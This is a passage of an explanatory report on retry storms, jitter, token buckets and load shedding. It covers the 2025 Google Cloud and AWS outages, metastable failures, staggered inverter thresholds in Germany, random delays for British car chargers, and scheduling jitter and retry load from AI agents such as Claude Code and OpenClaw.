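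A token bucket is a simple way to enforce such a budget. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, describes a client that adds a tenth of a token to a store of limited size whenever a request succeeds. Each retry uses one token, and the client cannot retry without one. Over time, it can make at most one retry for every ten successes. The stored tokens let it retry freely through a brief fault, but if every request keeps failing, the tokens run out and retries stop. This can end a retry storm, whereas random delays would only spread the retries out.

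Unlike a retry budget or a token bucket, a circuit breaker also reduces first tries. It stops all calls to a service for a time once the share of errors passes a threshold, which relieves an overloaded server. The Builders' Library warns, however, that circuit breakers are hard to test and can add considerably to recovery time. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, also objects that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Large services split their data over many machines, so when one machine fails, only some requests fail, but a breaker that reacts to those errors also blocks the requests that would have succeeded. One suggested compromise is a breaker that blocks only retries. Breakers with identical timers could also create a new herd, since clients that stopped together would resume together, so their pauses need jitter as well.

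Unlike the other measures, load shedding doesn't depend on the clients' software. When traffic exceeds capacity, the operator of the service rejects part of it and uses the capacity for the rest. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends dropping requests, including retries, before they reach the overloaded system. It explains that operators can't rely on clients to solve the problem because a mobile app may have millions of copies, and replacing a faulty version can take weeks. Load shedding is also the only one of these measures that works against an open-ended stream of first attempts. Some users get an error, though, and if their software retries each rejection without a retry budget, the load climbs as in Google's example of the server that received 100 requests too many.

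### What Amazon's libraries do by default

Amazon's client libraries now combine jitter with several of these limits. AWS made a revised set of rules the default on 10 November 2026, although availability still varies between programming languages. A client retries a request at most twice. It chooses each wait by full jitter, with a cap of 20 seconds. After a temporary fault such as a lost connection, the base is 50 milliseconds, so the first wait is between 0 and 50 milliseconds and the second between 0 and 100. If the service rejected the request because of a rate limit, the base is one second.

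Each client also has a token bucket that starts with 500 tokens. A retry takes 14 tokens after a temporary fault and 5 after a rate-limit error. A successful retry puts back the tokens it took, and a request that succeeds at the first attempt adds one. During a complete outage, a busy client can make 35 retries after temporary faults before the bucket is too low for another. When only some attempts fail, the bucket starts to drain once the failure rate exceeds about 22%. AWS raised the number of tokens taken by a retry after a temporary fault from 5 to 14 so that clients would stop retrying sooner in a long outage. Several older libraries, including those for Python and Java, previously had no standard quota in their default mode.

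These defaults would do little for the 10,000 phone apps whose server has just restarted. A lost connection counts as a temporary fault, so all 10,000 apps would make their first retry within 50 milliseconds. A server that can handle 200 requests a second can answer only ten in that time. Even the one-second base for rate-limit errors is far too short, since a herd of this size needed a spread of 200 seconds. The token bucket wouldn't stop the retries either, because each app has its own bucket and two failed retries use only 28 of its 500 tokens. Only the limit of three attempts would hold the total down, to 30,000 requests, and only if nothing above the library tries again. Many AI agents that each make a few calls through their own copy of a library would have the same weakness.

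The libraries offer an optional adaptive mode for programs that send many requests to a single service, which AWS says is common in AI workloads. This mode measures how often the service rejects requests, and it slows down first tries as well as retries. AWS doesn't recommend it for general use, because a client that sends requests to several services would slow them all down when only one service is overloaded.

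Better defaults also don't affect programs that override them. Anyone who has explicitly selected Amazon's older retry mode keeps it. In Redisson's library, an old setting for the retry interval still works, but it silently replaces backoff and jitter with a fixed wait. Lettuce, another Java database library that Redisson examined, doubles its wait between reconnection attempts from 1 millisecond up to a limit of 30 seconds, and every client follows the same sequence.

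## Two cloud outages of 2025 and the overload during recovery

Google and Amazon wrote much of the standard advice on retries, yet in 2025 each had a large outage in which an overload delayed recovery after engineers had dealt with the original fault. Random delays could have reduced Google's overload, which was a thundering herd, but they are much less useful against a backlog of unfinished work, which is mainly what Amazon had.

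### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before a request from a customer's program reaches one of Google's cloud services, a system called Service Control checks that the sender is authorized and within its usage quota. Many copies of Service Control, called tasks, run in each of Google's regions and read their rules from a table in a regional database. Google copies every rule change to all regions within seconds, so the regions are not fully independent.

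Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's detailed incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers introduced the code one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of rule appeared, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added such a rule with some fields left blank. The code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region. Restarted tasks read the same rule and crashed again, and requests to dozens of products, from cloud storage to Gmail, began to fail.

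The tasks crashed together because they ran the same code and received the same data at almost the same moment. Jitter in their retries would not have prevented this, but spreading the data more slowly might have, since engineers could have stopped the spread after the first region failed. AI agents that share a model and a prompt could fail in the same way if their developer sends all of them a faulty update at once.

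Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had an off switch for the new check ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In larger ones, such as us-central1, so many restarting tasks read from the same table that they overloaded the database. Google called this a "herd effect" and said Service Control lacked the randomized exponential backoff that would have prevented it.

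To end the overload, engineers limited how fast new tasks could start, which spread the reads over time, and sent some of the traffic to other databases, which added capacity. Limiting starts spreads out even the first reads, which backoff cannot do. Backoff begins only after a first attempt has failed, so tasks that start together still make their first read together unless each also waits a random time before it.

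According to Google's status dashboard (Google, 2025), the incident began at 10:49 a.m., all regions except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 p.m., and us-central1 recovered at 1:49 p.m. By these figures, the herd kept us-central1 down for about an hour longer than the slowest of the other regions. The programming error had already stopped Service Control worldwide, and the herd only prolonged the outage in some regions. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) therefore overstates the herd's role by calling it, rather than the error, the root cause.

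Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to check that all its systems use randomized exponential backoff. Most of its other measures concern the original crash. It will spread global data step by step, with time to check it along the way, and redesign Service Control so that a broken check lets requests through instead of blocking them. It will also put new code in critical programs behind feature flags, which let engineers turn the code on gradually. Google said that a flag would have exposed the error in internal testing. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, questions this claim because the code had been in production for two weeks without causing trouble. The doubt is reasonable, since a flag would have helped only if someone had tested a rule with blank fields.

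### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

The Amazon outage began in DNS, the internet directory that programs use to look up the numerical address behind a name. In each region, three identical programs called Enactors update the DNS entries for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A lock that only one Enactor can hold at a time makes them take turns.

Backoff contributed to the DynamoDB failure. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained that one Enactor in Northern Virginia failed to get the lock several times in a row, backed off each time and fell far behind the other two. When it got the lock, it installed a very old set of entries. Another Enactor was clearing out old sets and deleted this one, which left DynamoDB's name with no address. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers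 repaired it by hand.

Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the mechanisms involved, including the spare Enactors, the lock and the clean-up, were all meant to make the system more reliable. Later changes to the original design had introduced the error.

The table lists the times of the main events from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*. EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines.

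| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's name stops leading to an address |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the DNS entries, and EC2 begins to recover its servers |
| 2:40 a.m. | Customers can connect to DynamoDB again |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start to restart part of EC2's management system |
| 5:28 a.m. | EC2 has recovered all its servers, and some new virtual machines start |
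| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines get their network settings at normal speed |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 is back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main event ends |

The DNS fault lasted a little over two and a half hours. Nearly 12 hours of the outage came after its repair.

EC2's management system holds a lease on each physical server, which records that the server is under its control. To keep the lease valid, the system checks the server every few minutes, and these checks need DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired over two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

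At 2:25 a.m. the management system began to renew the leases, but there were so many that the renewals timed out. The system put them back in the queue, so it kept working without making progress, like the server that kept answering phone apps too late. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines in the management system. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts no longer waited behind old ones. All the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

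Recovery then moved the bottleneck to a separate system that sends network settings to each new virtual machine. This system had a large number of delayed changes to process and fell behind from 6:21 a.m., so new virtual machines could start without a working network connection. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, put some of these machines into service too early. Their health checks alternated between failing and succeeding, so working machines dropped in and out of service. This switching overloaded the system that runs the checks, which led to the automatic removal of still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

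### Herd or backlog?

A thundering herd overloads a system because many requests arrive at once, whereas a backlog is work that piled up while the system could not do it. Spreading out a backlog does not reduce the total processing it needs.

| Overload | Type | How engineers ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's tasks read one database table | Herd | Slowed the start of tasks and used other databases |
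| EC2 renewed its leases | Backlog, kept going by repeated attempts | Limited incoming work and emptied the queues |
| EC2 sent out network settings | Backlog | Reduced the load and worked through the changes |
| Load balancers checked machines | Neither, since false alarms created the extra work | Turned off the automatic removal of machines |

The lease renewals partly resembled a thundering herd, because they could all begin once DynamoDB returned. But the leases had expired gradually, and AWS attributes the collapse to the number of servers rather than to a burst of requests. Random delays of a few seconds would have made little difference. To keep the queue short, the system would have had to spread the renewals over at least the time it needed to process them all, probably more than an hour, judging by how long they took after the restarts.

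AI agents could create both problems. If a service they use goes down and they keep accepting tasks from users, they may all return at once, each with more work to send than usual. Jitter addresses only the simultaneous return. For the accumulated work, the service has to limit how much it accepts, or the agents have to drop tasks that no longer matter.

### Did customers' retries cause the Amazon outage?

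Several accounts of the October outage blame a retry storm from customers' software. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* says that millions of virtual machines and other programs retried together when DynamoDB returned, which overwhelmed it and made DNS fail again. DZone's *why retries are more dangerous than failures* claims that client apps' retries kept a struggling database down for hours. *TL;DR*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, says that EC2, other AWS services and customers all retried at once and saturated both DynamoDB and EC2.

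The official report does not support these accounts. It describes no second DNS failure and no overload of DynamoDB. Customers could connect to the database again within 15 minutes of the repair. Until the repair, DynamoDB's domain name did not resolve to an address, so programs that relied on the name could not have overloaded the database with retries. They could have overloaded DNS with repeated lookups, but in Kazuya's transcript, Howard says that Amazon's DNS service behaved normally throughout. Stored DNS answers also expired at different times during those 15 minutes, which probably spread out the reconnections.

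*TL;DR* correctly says that EC2's management system collapsed under repeated work, but by AWS's account the system generated that work itself. Customers' software probably retried when it could not start new virtual machines, and this may have made recovery harder. However, AWS gives no figures for these retries, does not name missing jitter as a cause, and proposes no change to customers' retry settings. AWS is describing its own failure, but it had little reason to hide a retry storm among its customers, since that would have been less embarrassing than a collapse for which it had no recovery procedure.

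The popular explanation fits an earlier DynamoDB outage better. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a brief network fault on 20 September 2015, after which many storage servers requested their data assignments from a central service at the same time. A popular new feature had made the responses much larger, so many arrived after the time limit. The storage servers then stopped serving customers and retried. The retries slowed the central service so much that servers unaffected by the network fault began going out of service too, and within 18 minutes about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

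Engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too overloaded to accept their commands. Nearly three hours after the fault, they paused requests to the service, which reduced retries enough for them to add the capacity. This was both a herd and a retry storm, but even here the clients that retried were Amazon's own servers. Afterwards AWS added more capacity, made the storage servers send requests less often and allowed each request more time to complete.

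### Why repairing the fault is not enough

The 2015 network fault was brief, but the overload lasted for hours. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues named such events metastable failures, using simplified examples from Facebook. In their account, a system running close to capacity is vulnerable. It works normally until a trigger, such as a burst of requests, temporarily overloads it. The overload then starts a sustaining effect, a feedback loop that creates extra work.

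Suppose a server receives 200 new requests a second and can handle 300. Its clients retry a failed request at most twice. A fault cuts the server's capacity to 100 a second for a few minutes. The queue grows until every request times out, and since each one then leads to three attempts, the load rises to 600 a second. When engineers repair the fault, capacity returns to 300, but the load is still 600, so the queue stays full, requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

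As with the phone apps, this assumes the server spends time on requests whose clients have given up. If it worked only on live requests, it could complete up to 300 a second, more than the 200 new ones arriving, so the overload would end by itself.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

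Safe load = normal capacity / greatest possible amplification

The amplification is the factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, times the factor by which it can reduce capacity. In the example, only the load changes, by a factor of up to three, so the safe load is 300/3 = 100 new requests a second. To recover, the operators would have to turn away more than half of the 200 new requests, although the server can normally handle all of them. No load is safe if clients retry forever, but with a retry budget of 10%, the amplification would be only 1.1 and the safe load would rise to about 270 new requests a second.

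Jitter doesn't appear in the formula. It can keep a herd from becoming the trigger, but it does not remove the feedback.

Few operators keep their systems below the safe load, because that would leave most of their capacity unused. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database. Its answers then come too late to refill the cache, so the overload can continue even if no client retries.

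### How small a difference decides the outcome

Above the safe load, the outcome depends on the size and length of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this on a MongoDB database with three copies of its data. A client program completed about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. They then briefly cut most of the main server's computing power.

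| Computing power removed | Duration | Requests per second before the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by around 90% to 600 a second. The server regained full computing power after 10 seconds, but the database was still overloaded when the test ended several minutes later. A fault one second longer or two percentage points larger was enough to turn a brief slowdown into a lasting failure, so a system that has survived many faults may still fail under a slightly larger one.

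A case at Twitter shows how hard it can be to judge what recovery requires. During a test at peak load, a core service's queue grew, and the waiting jobs filled its memory. The service then spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the jobs and made the queue longer. Operators reduced the load below its pre-test level, but more and more requests still failed. The service recovered only after a restart, as EC2's management system did in 2025.

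### How often retries sustain a failure

Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. The paper's text lists 11, and its summary table adds a twelfth, an AWS outage in December 2021. Other failures continued because of growing queues, error handling that used a lot of resources, or servers that passed their load on to others as they failed.

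Engineers ended more than 55% of the failures by reducing the load directly, for example by rejecting requests. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% were sudden increases in load, so most of these failures did not begin with a thundering herd. According to the survey, metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade, including the one in 2015.

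These shares apply to metastable failures, not to outages in general. The survey covers only incidents serious enough for a public report, and some reports had too little detail for a firm classification. The researchers also used retries as one sign of a metastable failure, which may have raised the share of failures involving retries.

The collapse of EC2's lease renewal in 2025 fits the theory closely. The loss of DynamoDB was the trigger, and the timed-out work that went back into the queue was the sustaining effect. The collapse therefore continued after DynamoDB was restored, until engineers limited the work and emptied the queues. Google's case is less certain. Its tasks may have kept the database overloaded by repeating failed reads, as the missing backoff suggests, but Google does not say how much of the load came from retries and how much from first reads.

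Engineers can look for such weaknesses before an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines simple mathematical models with simulations and stand-in services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. After the October outage, AWS said it would add tests of how EC2's management system recovers its leases, and would make the systems that distribute EC2's network settings accept less work as their queues grow. Because that limit depends on the backlog, it works whether requests arrive together or spread out, and whether they are retries or new.

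## Random delays required by law for electrical devices

Google and Amazon owned the machines that overloaded their services in 2025, so their engineers could change how those machines behaved. On an electricity grid, households and businesses own much of the equipment, and one built-in rule can make hundreds of thousands of their devices act at once. Germany discovered such a rule in solar installations already on people's roofs. Great Britain tried to prevent the problem before most drivers had bought an electric car charger. Both governments required devices to vary in how they behave.

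### The 50.2 hertz problem

The current in European grids alternates about 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power plants generate more than customers use, and falls when they generate less. It is practically the same at any moment from Portugal to Poland, so every device on the continental grid receives the same signal at the same time.

Solar installations feed the grid through an inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 made generators on Germany's local low-voltage lines switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz, according to Michael Döring of Ecofys, a consulting firm that studied the problem for the German government and grid operators. This is sensible for a single installation, because a high frequency means there is too much power. An abnormal frequency can also mean that a local line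 has lost its connection to the main grid, and panels that keep such a line live can endanger people.

Solar power was negligible when the rule began. By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of it, roughly 70% on low-voltage lines. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, counted 14 GW of German panels with the 50.2 hertz setting, and 19.2 GW across the continental grid, in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2013). The study assumed that panels would be producing at 75% of full power, so Germany alone would lose 10.5 GW in an instant if they all disconnected together. Germany's economics ministry (BMWi) gives a similar figure of 9 GW in *Grid-related ancillary services*, and says the European balancing reserve can make up for at most 3 GW. A modest surplus of power could therefore set off a thundering herd of disconnections, causing a shortage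 three times as large as the reserve.

According to Döring, the frequency in Germany reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, when there were few solar panels to switch off. The frequency could also reach that level without a disaster. ENTSO-E recorded about 50.1 hertz in normal operation around midday on 4 May 2012, and a sudden loss of 2 GW of demand, such as when a cable exporting power from France to Britain fails, typically adds another 0.1 hertz.

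ENTSO-E simulated that combination with the 8.7 GW of panels that would still have the old setting after Germany and Italy finished their planned conversions. The frequency rose to 50.2 hertz and then fell below the thresholds of other generators.

| Frequency | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50.2 hertz | 6.5 GW of generation disconnects |
| 49.8 hertz | Another 0.1 GW disconnects |
| 49.7 hertz | Another 1.7 GW disconnects |
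| 49.5 hertz | Another 10.4 GW disconnects, much of it German wind power |
| 49.0 hertz | Grid operators automatically cut off some customers |

When ENTSO-E reduced the capacity of panels with the old setting to 6 GW, the frequency stopped falling just above 49.7 hertz. ENTSO-E therefore recommended limiting these panels to 6 GW across the whole continental grid.

The simulation probably overstates how common the danger was, because it combines very low demand with very strong sunshine. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the economics ministry, point out that demand is usually lowest at night. They simulated every hour of a year with the generators that remained after most of the conversions. Starting from 50.1 hertz, a loss of 2 GW of demand pushed the frequency past 50.2 hertz in nearly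 400 hours. All of those hours were at night, and at most 0.65 GW of generation disconnected. A larger disturbance on a sunny day could still have caused the cascade.

### How Germany spread the thresholds

In July 2012 the government issued the System Stability Ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes*, 2012). For low-voltage lines, it covers solar installations of more than 10 kilowatts that went into service between September 2005 and the end of 2011. The preferred remedy is for the inverter to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. All inverters can then follow the same curve without a sudden loss of power, so identical devices are safe if their response is gradual enough.

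Many older inverters could only switch off completely. The ordinance replaces their 50.2 hertz threshold with thresholds between 50.25 and 51.00 hertz, in steps of 0.05 hertz. Grid operators must assign these thresholds so that they spread the affected capacity evenly over the range. An inverter is exempt if even this change would require replacing it.

Suppose panels with the old setting are producing 8 GW and a fault leaves the grid with a 2 GW surplus. At 50.2 hertz all 8 GW disconnect, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 6 GW. If the panels are instead spread evenly over the 16 new thresholds, 0.5 GW disconnects at each step. By 50.40 hertz, four steps have removed the surplus, the frequency stops rising and the other 6 GW keep running. The first disconnections make the rest unnecessary, whereas requests spread out by jitter must all still be handled.

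This calculation ignores the balancing reserve and the fraction of a second that inverters need to react. If the frequency rises quickly, it may pass several thresholds before the first group has switched off. Döring and colleagues note that the ordinance does not define these inverters' reaction time, and say it is still unclear how the staggered thresholds affect the grid.

FNN, the technical body that drew up the new settings, calls the spread a "stochastic distribution" in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), but each inverter keeps its assigned threshold permanently, much as each machine at Amazon keeps a constant delay. The owner of the inverter with the lowest threshold always loses production first, but this matters little because such high frequencies are rare.

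The ordinance also lets an inverter with one of the staggered thresholds reconnect once the frequency is back at that threshold, but only after at least 30 seconds, so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly. For small generators in general, ENTSO-E recommended waiting until the frequency had been stable for one to five minutes, then raising output by no more than 20% of full power a minute, because a faster return could disturb the grid again.

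Changing a setting on the inverters took years. FNN expected that technicians would have to visit most sites, because remote maintenance often worked only at installations much larger than 100 kilowatts. It estimated that they could convert 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month, at a total cost of 65 to 175 million euros. The ordinance set deadlines between August 2013 and December 2014, starting with the largest installations. Döring and colleagues reported that the solar program covered about 500,000 installations totaling 14.5 GW, and that the conversion of generators with the 50.2 hertz setting was complete by the end of 2018. They estimated that Germany could still lose between 2.65 and 3.35 GW at once, close to its ENTSO-E limit of 3.16 GW. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for their old inverters to wear out.

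A second German program dealt with wind, biomass and other plants that disconnected when the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. BMWi put their capacity at 27 GW. The program lowered this threshold to 47.5 hertz instead of spreading it, because a low frequency means that power is already short and every plant that disconnects makes the shortage worse. Operators had to spread only the upper thresholds, since jitter suits actions that are useful in small numbers and harmful when everyone takes them together.

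### Ten minutes for British car chargers

Electric cars can cause a similar jump in demand when a cheap night tariff begins. Drivers plug in after work and set their chargers to wait for the lower price, so thousands of chargers may start in the same second. In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require chargers to add a random delay. According to government guidance for sellers, *Regulations*, the rules apply to chargers for homes and workplaces sold since 30 June 2022, but not to public or rapid chargers.

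Before a charger starts charging or changes its charging rate, it must by default wait a random time of up to ten minutes. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be adjustable over a communications network, although the regulations do not specify who may adjust it. The owner can cancel each delay, unless doing so could endanger someone. The charger skips the delay if another system has already applied an equivalent one, or if it is providing a fast-response service to help balance the grid.

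Suppose 100,000 cars are waiting for the same tariff, and each will draw 7 kilowatts for several hours.

| | No delay | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargers that start in the first second | 100,000 | About 167 | About 56 |
| Total demand after 1 second | 700 MW | 1.2 MW | 0.4 MW |
| Total demand after 1 minute | 700 MW | 70 MW | 23 MW |
| Total demand after 10 minutes | 700 MW | 700 MW | 233 MW |
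| Total demand after 30 minutes | 700 MW | 700 MW | 700 MW |

The delay gives power plants time to adjust, but it does not lower the eventual demand. A request to a server may take milliseconds, so most early requests finish before the later ones arrive. But cars charge for hours, so after ten minutes they are all charging together. If a local cable cannot carry that load, the delay only postpones the overload. To prevent it, some cars would have to charge later in the night or more slowly.

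The delay helps much less if some owners cancel it. If one in five does, 20,000 chargers start at once and add 140 MW in the first second, more than 100 times the increase when every charger is delayed. The delay must also be longer when there are more cars. A million chargers would need to spread their starts over 100 minutes to match the rate of 100,000 chargers over ten minutes, but the devices are only required to support delays of up to 30 minutes.

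*Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (Department for Transport, 2021) reports that many respondents to the government's consultation supported the delay, particularly after a power outage, when all connected cars could start charging at once. But many also worried about inconvenience to drivers and asked for a short maximum delay and a way to override it. In response, the government set a ten-minute default with an option to cancel. It followed the example of Britain's smart meters, which already used random delays, and said it might have to lengthen the default as the number of electric cars grew.

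Another part of the regulations could cause many chargers to start at once, which the random delay is meant to prevent. Chargers must come with default charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks, from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 10 p.m. Respondents had warned that a fixed off-peak period could produce a second peak, so the Department for Transport defined only the peak hours, hoping that sellers would choose different starting times. If they all choose 10 p.m., only the random delay keeps their chargers from starting together.

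The UK Government's consultation draft, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), would replace the 2021 rules and extend the delay to home batteries and electric heating such as heat pumps. It keeps the limits of 10 and 30 minutes but would let a "load controller", a company that signals devices to change their electricity use, adjust the delay remotely. Users could still cancel the delay, but it would apply again the next time the device operated.

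Official studies of the 2021 rules have dealt mainly with how people apply them. The energy department (DESNZ) says in its *Smart Charging Process Evaluation Methodology Report* that its evaluation mainly aimed to understand how the regulations were implemented and how industry and consumers responded. Such results cannot establish how much the delay has steadied the grid. *Assessing compliance with the EVSCP Regulations 2021*, published in March 2026 by the regulator, OPSS, examines ways to test whether chargers follow the rules.

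### Why owners needed a law

The British rule delays charging by an average of five minutes, which hardly matters overnight. But owners gain almost nothing from their own delay, because one charger adds only 7 kW to a 700 MW jump in demand. Everyone benefits from a stable grid, including owners who cancel their delay. Manufacturers also have little reason to add a delay voluntarily, because a charger that starts late may seem worse than a competitor's. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage by applying to every seller.

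The Department for Transport makes a similar argument for flexible charging in general: all customers pay for stronger networks through their bills, so all of them save money when cars charge at better times. The department also concluded that its aims were unlikely to be met without regulation.

The law requires sellers to include the delay, but drivers can cancel it, so the rule depends on most people keeping the default. They plausibly will when the delay only means losing a few minutes of charging while they sleep. People are much more tempted to skip a delay when goods are scarce, as in a ticket sale.

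German owners had even less reason to act, since a new threshold would not benefit them and required a technician's visit. They were also not at fault, because an official rule had caused the dangerous uniformity. The ordinance therefore made local grid operators do the work and let them recover half of the additional cost through network charges. Döring says that a renewable energy levy also covered part of the cost and that owners paid nothing, but they could lose their guaranteed price for solar power if they refused to cooperate.

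Some agent schedulers already add jitter without being legally required to. Companies that run AI agents can also change default settings centrally, so one software update could spread out agents that would otherwise act together, whereas Germany had to send technicians to hundreds of thousands of sites. But a faulty update could also reach every agent at once, as in Google's outage. The Department for Transport warns that hackers who gained control of chargers or their control systems could threaten grid stability.

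A provider also has a stronger incentive than a car owner to prevent some overloads, because its agents may all depend on its own servers. But if the agents overload another company's website, that company suffers most of the harm, and the provider may have as little reason to slow them down as a car owner has to wait ten minutes.

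## Scheduled runs, retries and API load from AI agents in use

The schedulers in Claude Code and OpenClaw already contain jitter. Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through chat apps. Both let users schedule tasks in the notation of cron, a Unix program that starts jobs at set times. People tend to choose round times, so without jitter many tasks would start in the same second.

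### Jitter in two agent schedulers

Claude Code starts a recurring task late by up to half the interval between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes. An hourly task can start up to 30 minutes late, and one that runs every ten minutes up to five minutes late. Anthropic says in its documentation that if every task ran exactly on schedule, many would call its API (the interface through which programs send requests to its models) at the same moment. Tasks that run every five minutes are not delayed. Claude Code starts each of those runs 15 seconds sooner, so that it can still use the prompt cache, a store of already processed text that expires after five minutes.

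A one-time task runs up to 90 seconds early if it is set for the hour or half hour, and on time otherwise. Anthropic advises users who need exact timing to choose a time such as 9:03, which also avoids the times when many other tasks are scheduled.

OpenClaw delays tasks that recur at the start of the hour by up to five minutes, and users can change or turn off this delay. But it starts tasks with a fixed hour, such as 7:00 every day, exactly on time. Presumably people want daily tasks to be punctual, but these tasks are also the most likely to coincide. OpenClaw's documentation uses a morning briefing at 7:00 as an example. Nous Research, which makes another agent with a scheduler, gives the example of a job set for 8:00. Tasks that run on Anthropic's servers default to 9:00 local time, plus a delay of a few minutes.

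Both programs give a recurring task a fixed offset instead of drawing a new delay for each run. An hourly task with an offset of 14 minutes runs at 14 minutes past every hour. With a new random delay of up to 30 minutes for each run, successive runs could be 30 to 90 minutes apart, which would be awkward for a task that checks something every hour. The two methods spread the load equally well across many tasks, but fixed offsets make an overload easier to recognize, as with Amazon's scheduled jobs. The offset has to come from something that differs between tasks. If a program computed it from the wording of the task, all copies of a popular template would run at the same time.

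Suppose 100,000 tasks are due at the start of every hour, and each takes five minutes.

| Spread | Tasks that start per second | Most tasks running at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 in the first second | 100,000 |
| 5 minutes (OpenClaw) | 333 | About 100,000 |
| 30 minutes (Claude Code) | 56 | About 16,700 |
| The whole hour | 28 | About 8,300 |

Spreading the start times over five minutes greatly reduces the initial surge, but the first tasks are only just finishing when the last ones start, so nearly all of them still run at once. For agents that work for several minutes, the spread has to be longer than the work to lower that peak. Similarly, a ten-minute delay does not lower the eventual demand from car chargers, because cars charge for much longer than that.

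The two programs differ more for daily tasks. If 100,000 daily tasks were set for 9:00 in one time zone, Claude Code would spread their starts over 30 minutes, whereas OpenClaw would start them all at 9:00. Claude Code would spread the same number of one-time tasks over only 90 seconds, starting about 1,100 a second.

Claude Code also avoids a backlog like the one that delayed Amazon's recovery. If a task comes due several times while the agent is busy, the task runs only once afterwards. When a user reopens a session, Claude Code skips the runs it missed.

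Jitter in a scheduler spreads out only tasks that run on a schedule. OpenClaw's *Automations* also mentions external triggers, such as an incoming email or a message from another program. An event that reaches thousands of agents could start them all at once unless something else staggers them.

### Retries by libraries, frameworks and models

An agent can retry after a failed request at three layers. The network library, which handles the connection, repeats the same request within milliseconds or seconds. The agent framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, can repeat a tool call or a whole task. If the error reaches the model, the model can call the tool again, try a different one or give up.

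Many network libraries, including Amazon's, have built-in backoff and jitter. Agent frameworks vary in how they handle errors. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model advice on what to change, while OpenAI's sends the error to the model as a message. OpenClaw's *Cron Jobs* (2026) describes three retries for a failed one-time task, after 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, and does not mention jitter. If an overloaded model provider rejected 10,000 reminders set for 9:00, most would retry at about 9:00:30, and those that failed again would retry a minute later.

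Some of the usual controls do not apply when the model itself retries a request. A retry budget in the network library counts the model's next attempt as a new request, so the budget does not limit it. No backoff rule sets the wait between attempts, which is the time the model takes to choose its next action.

tianpan.co's *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding* argues that this makes agents dangerous clients. A person who sees an error may come back after a minute, but an agent tries again almost immediately, and thousands of agents with the same retry settings do so together. When the retries run out, the model looks for another tool and moves the load to a service that was not in trouble. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements. For large numbers of agents in actual use, there seem to be only such practitioners' reports.

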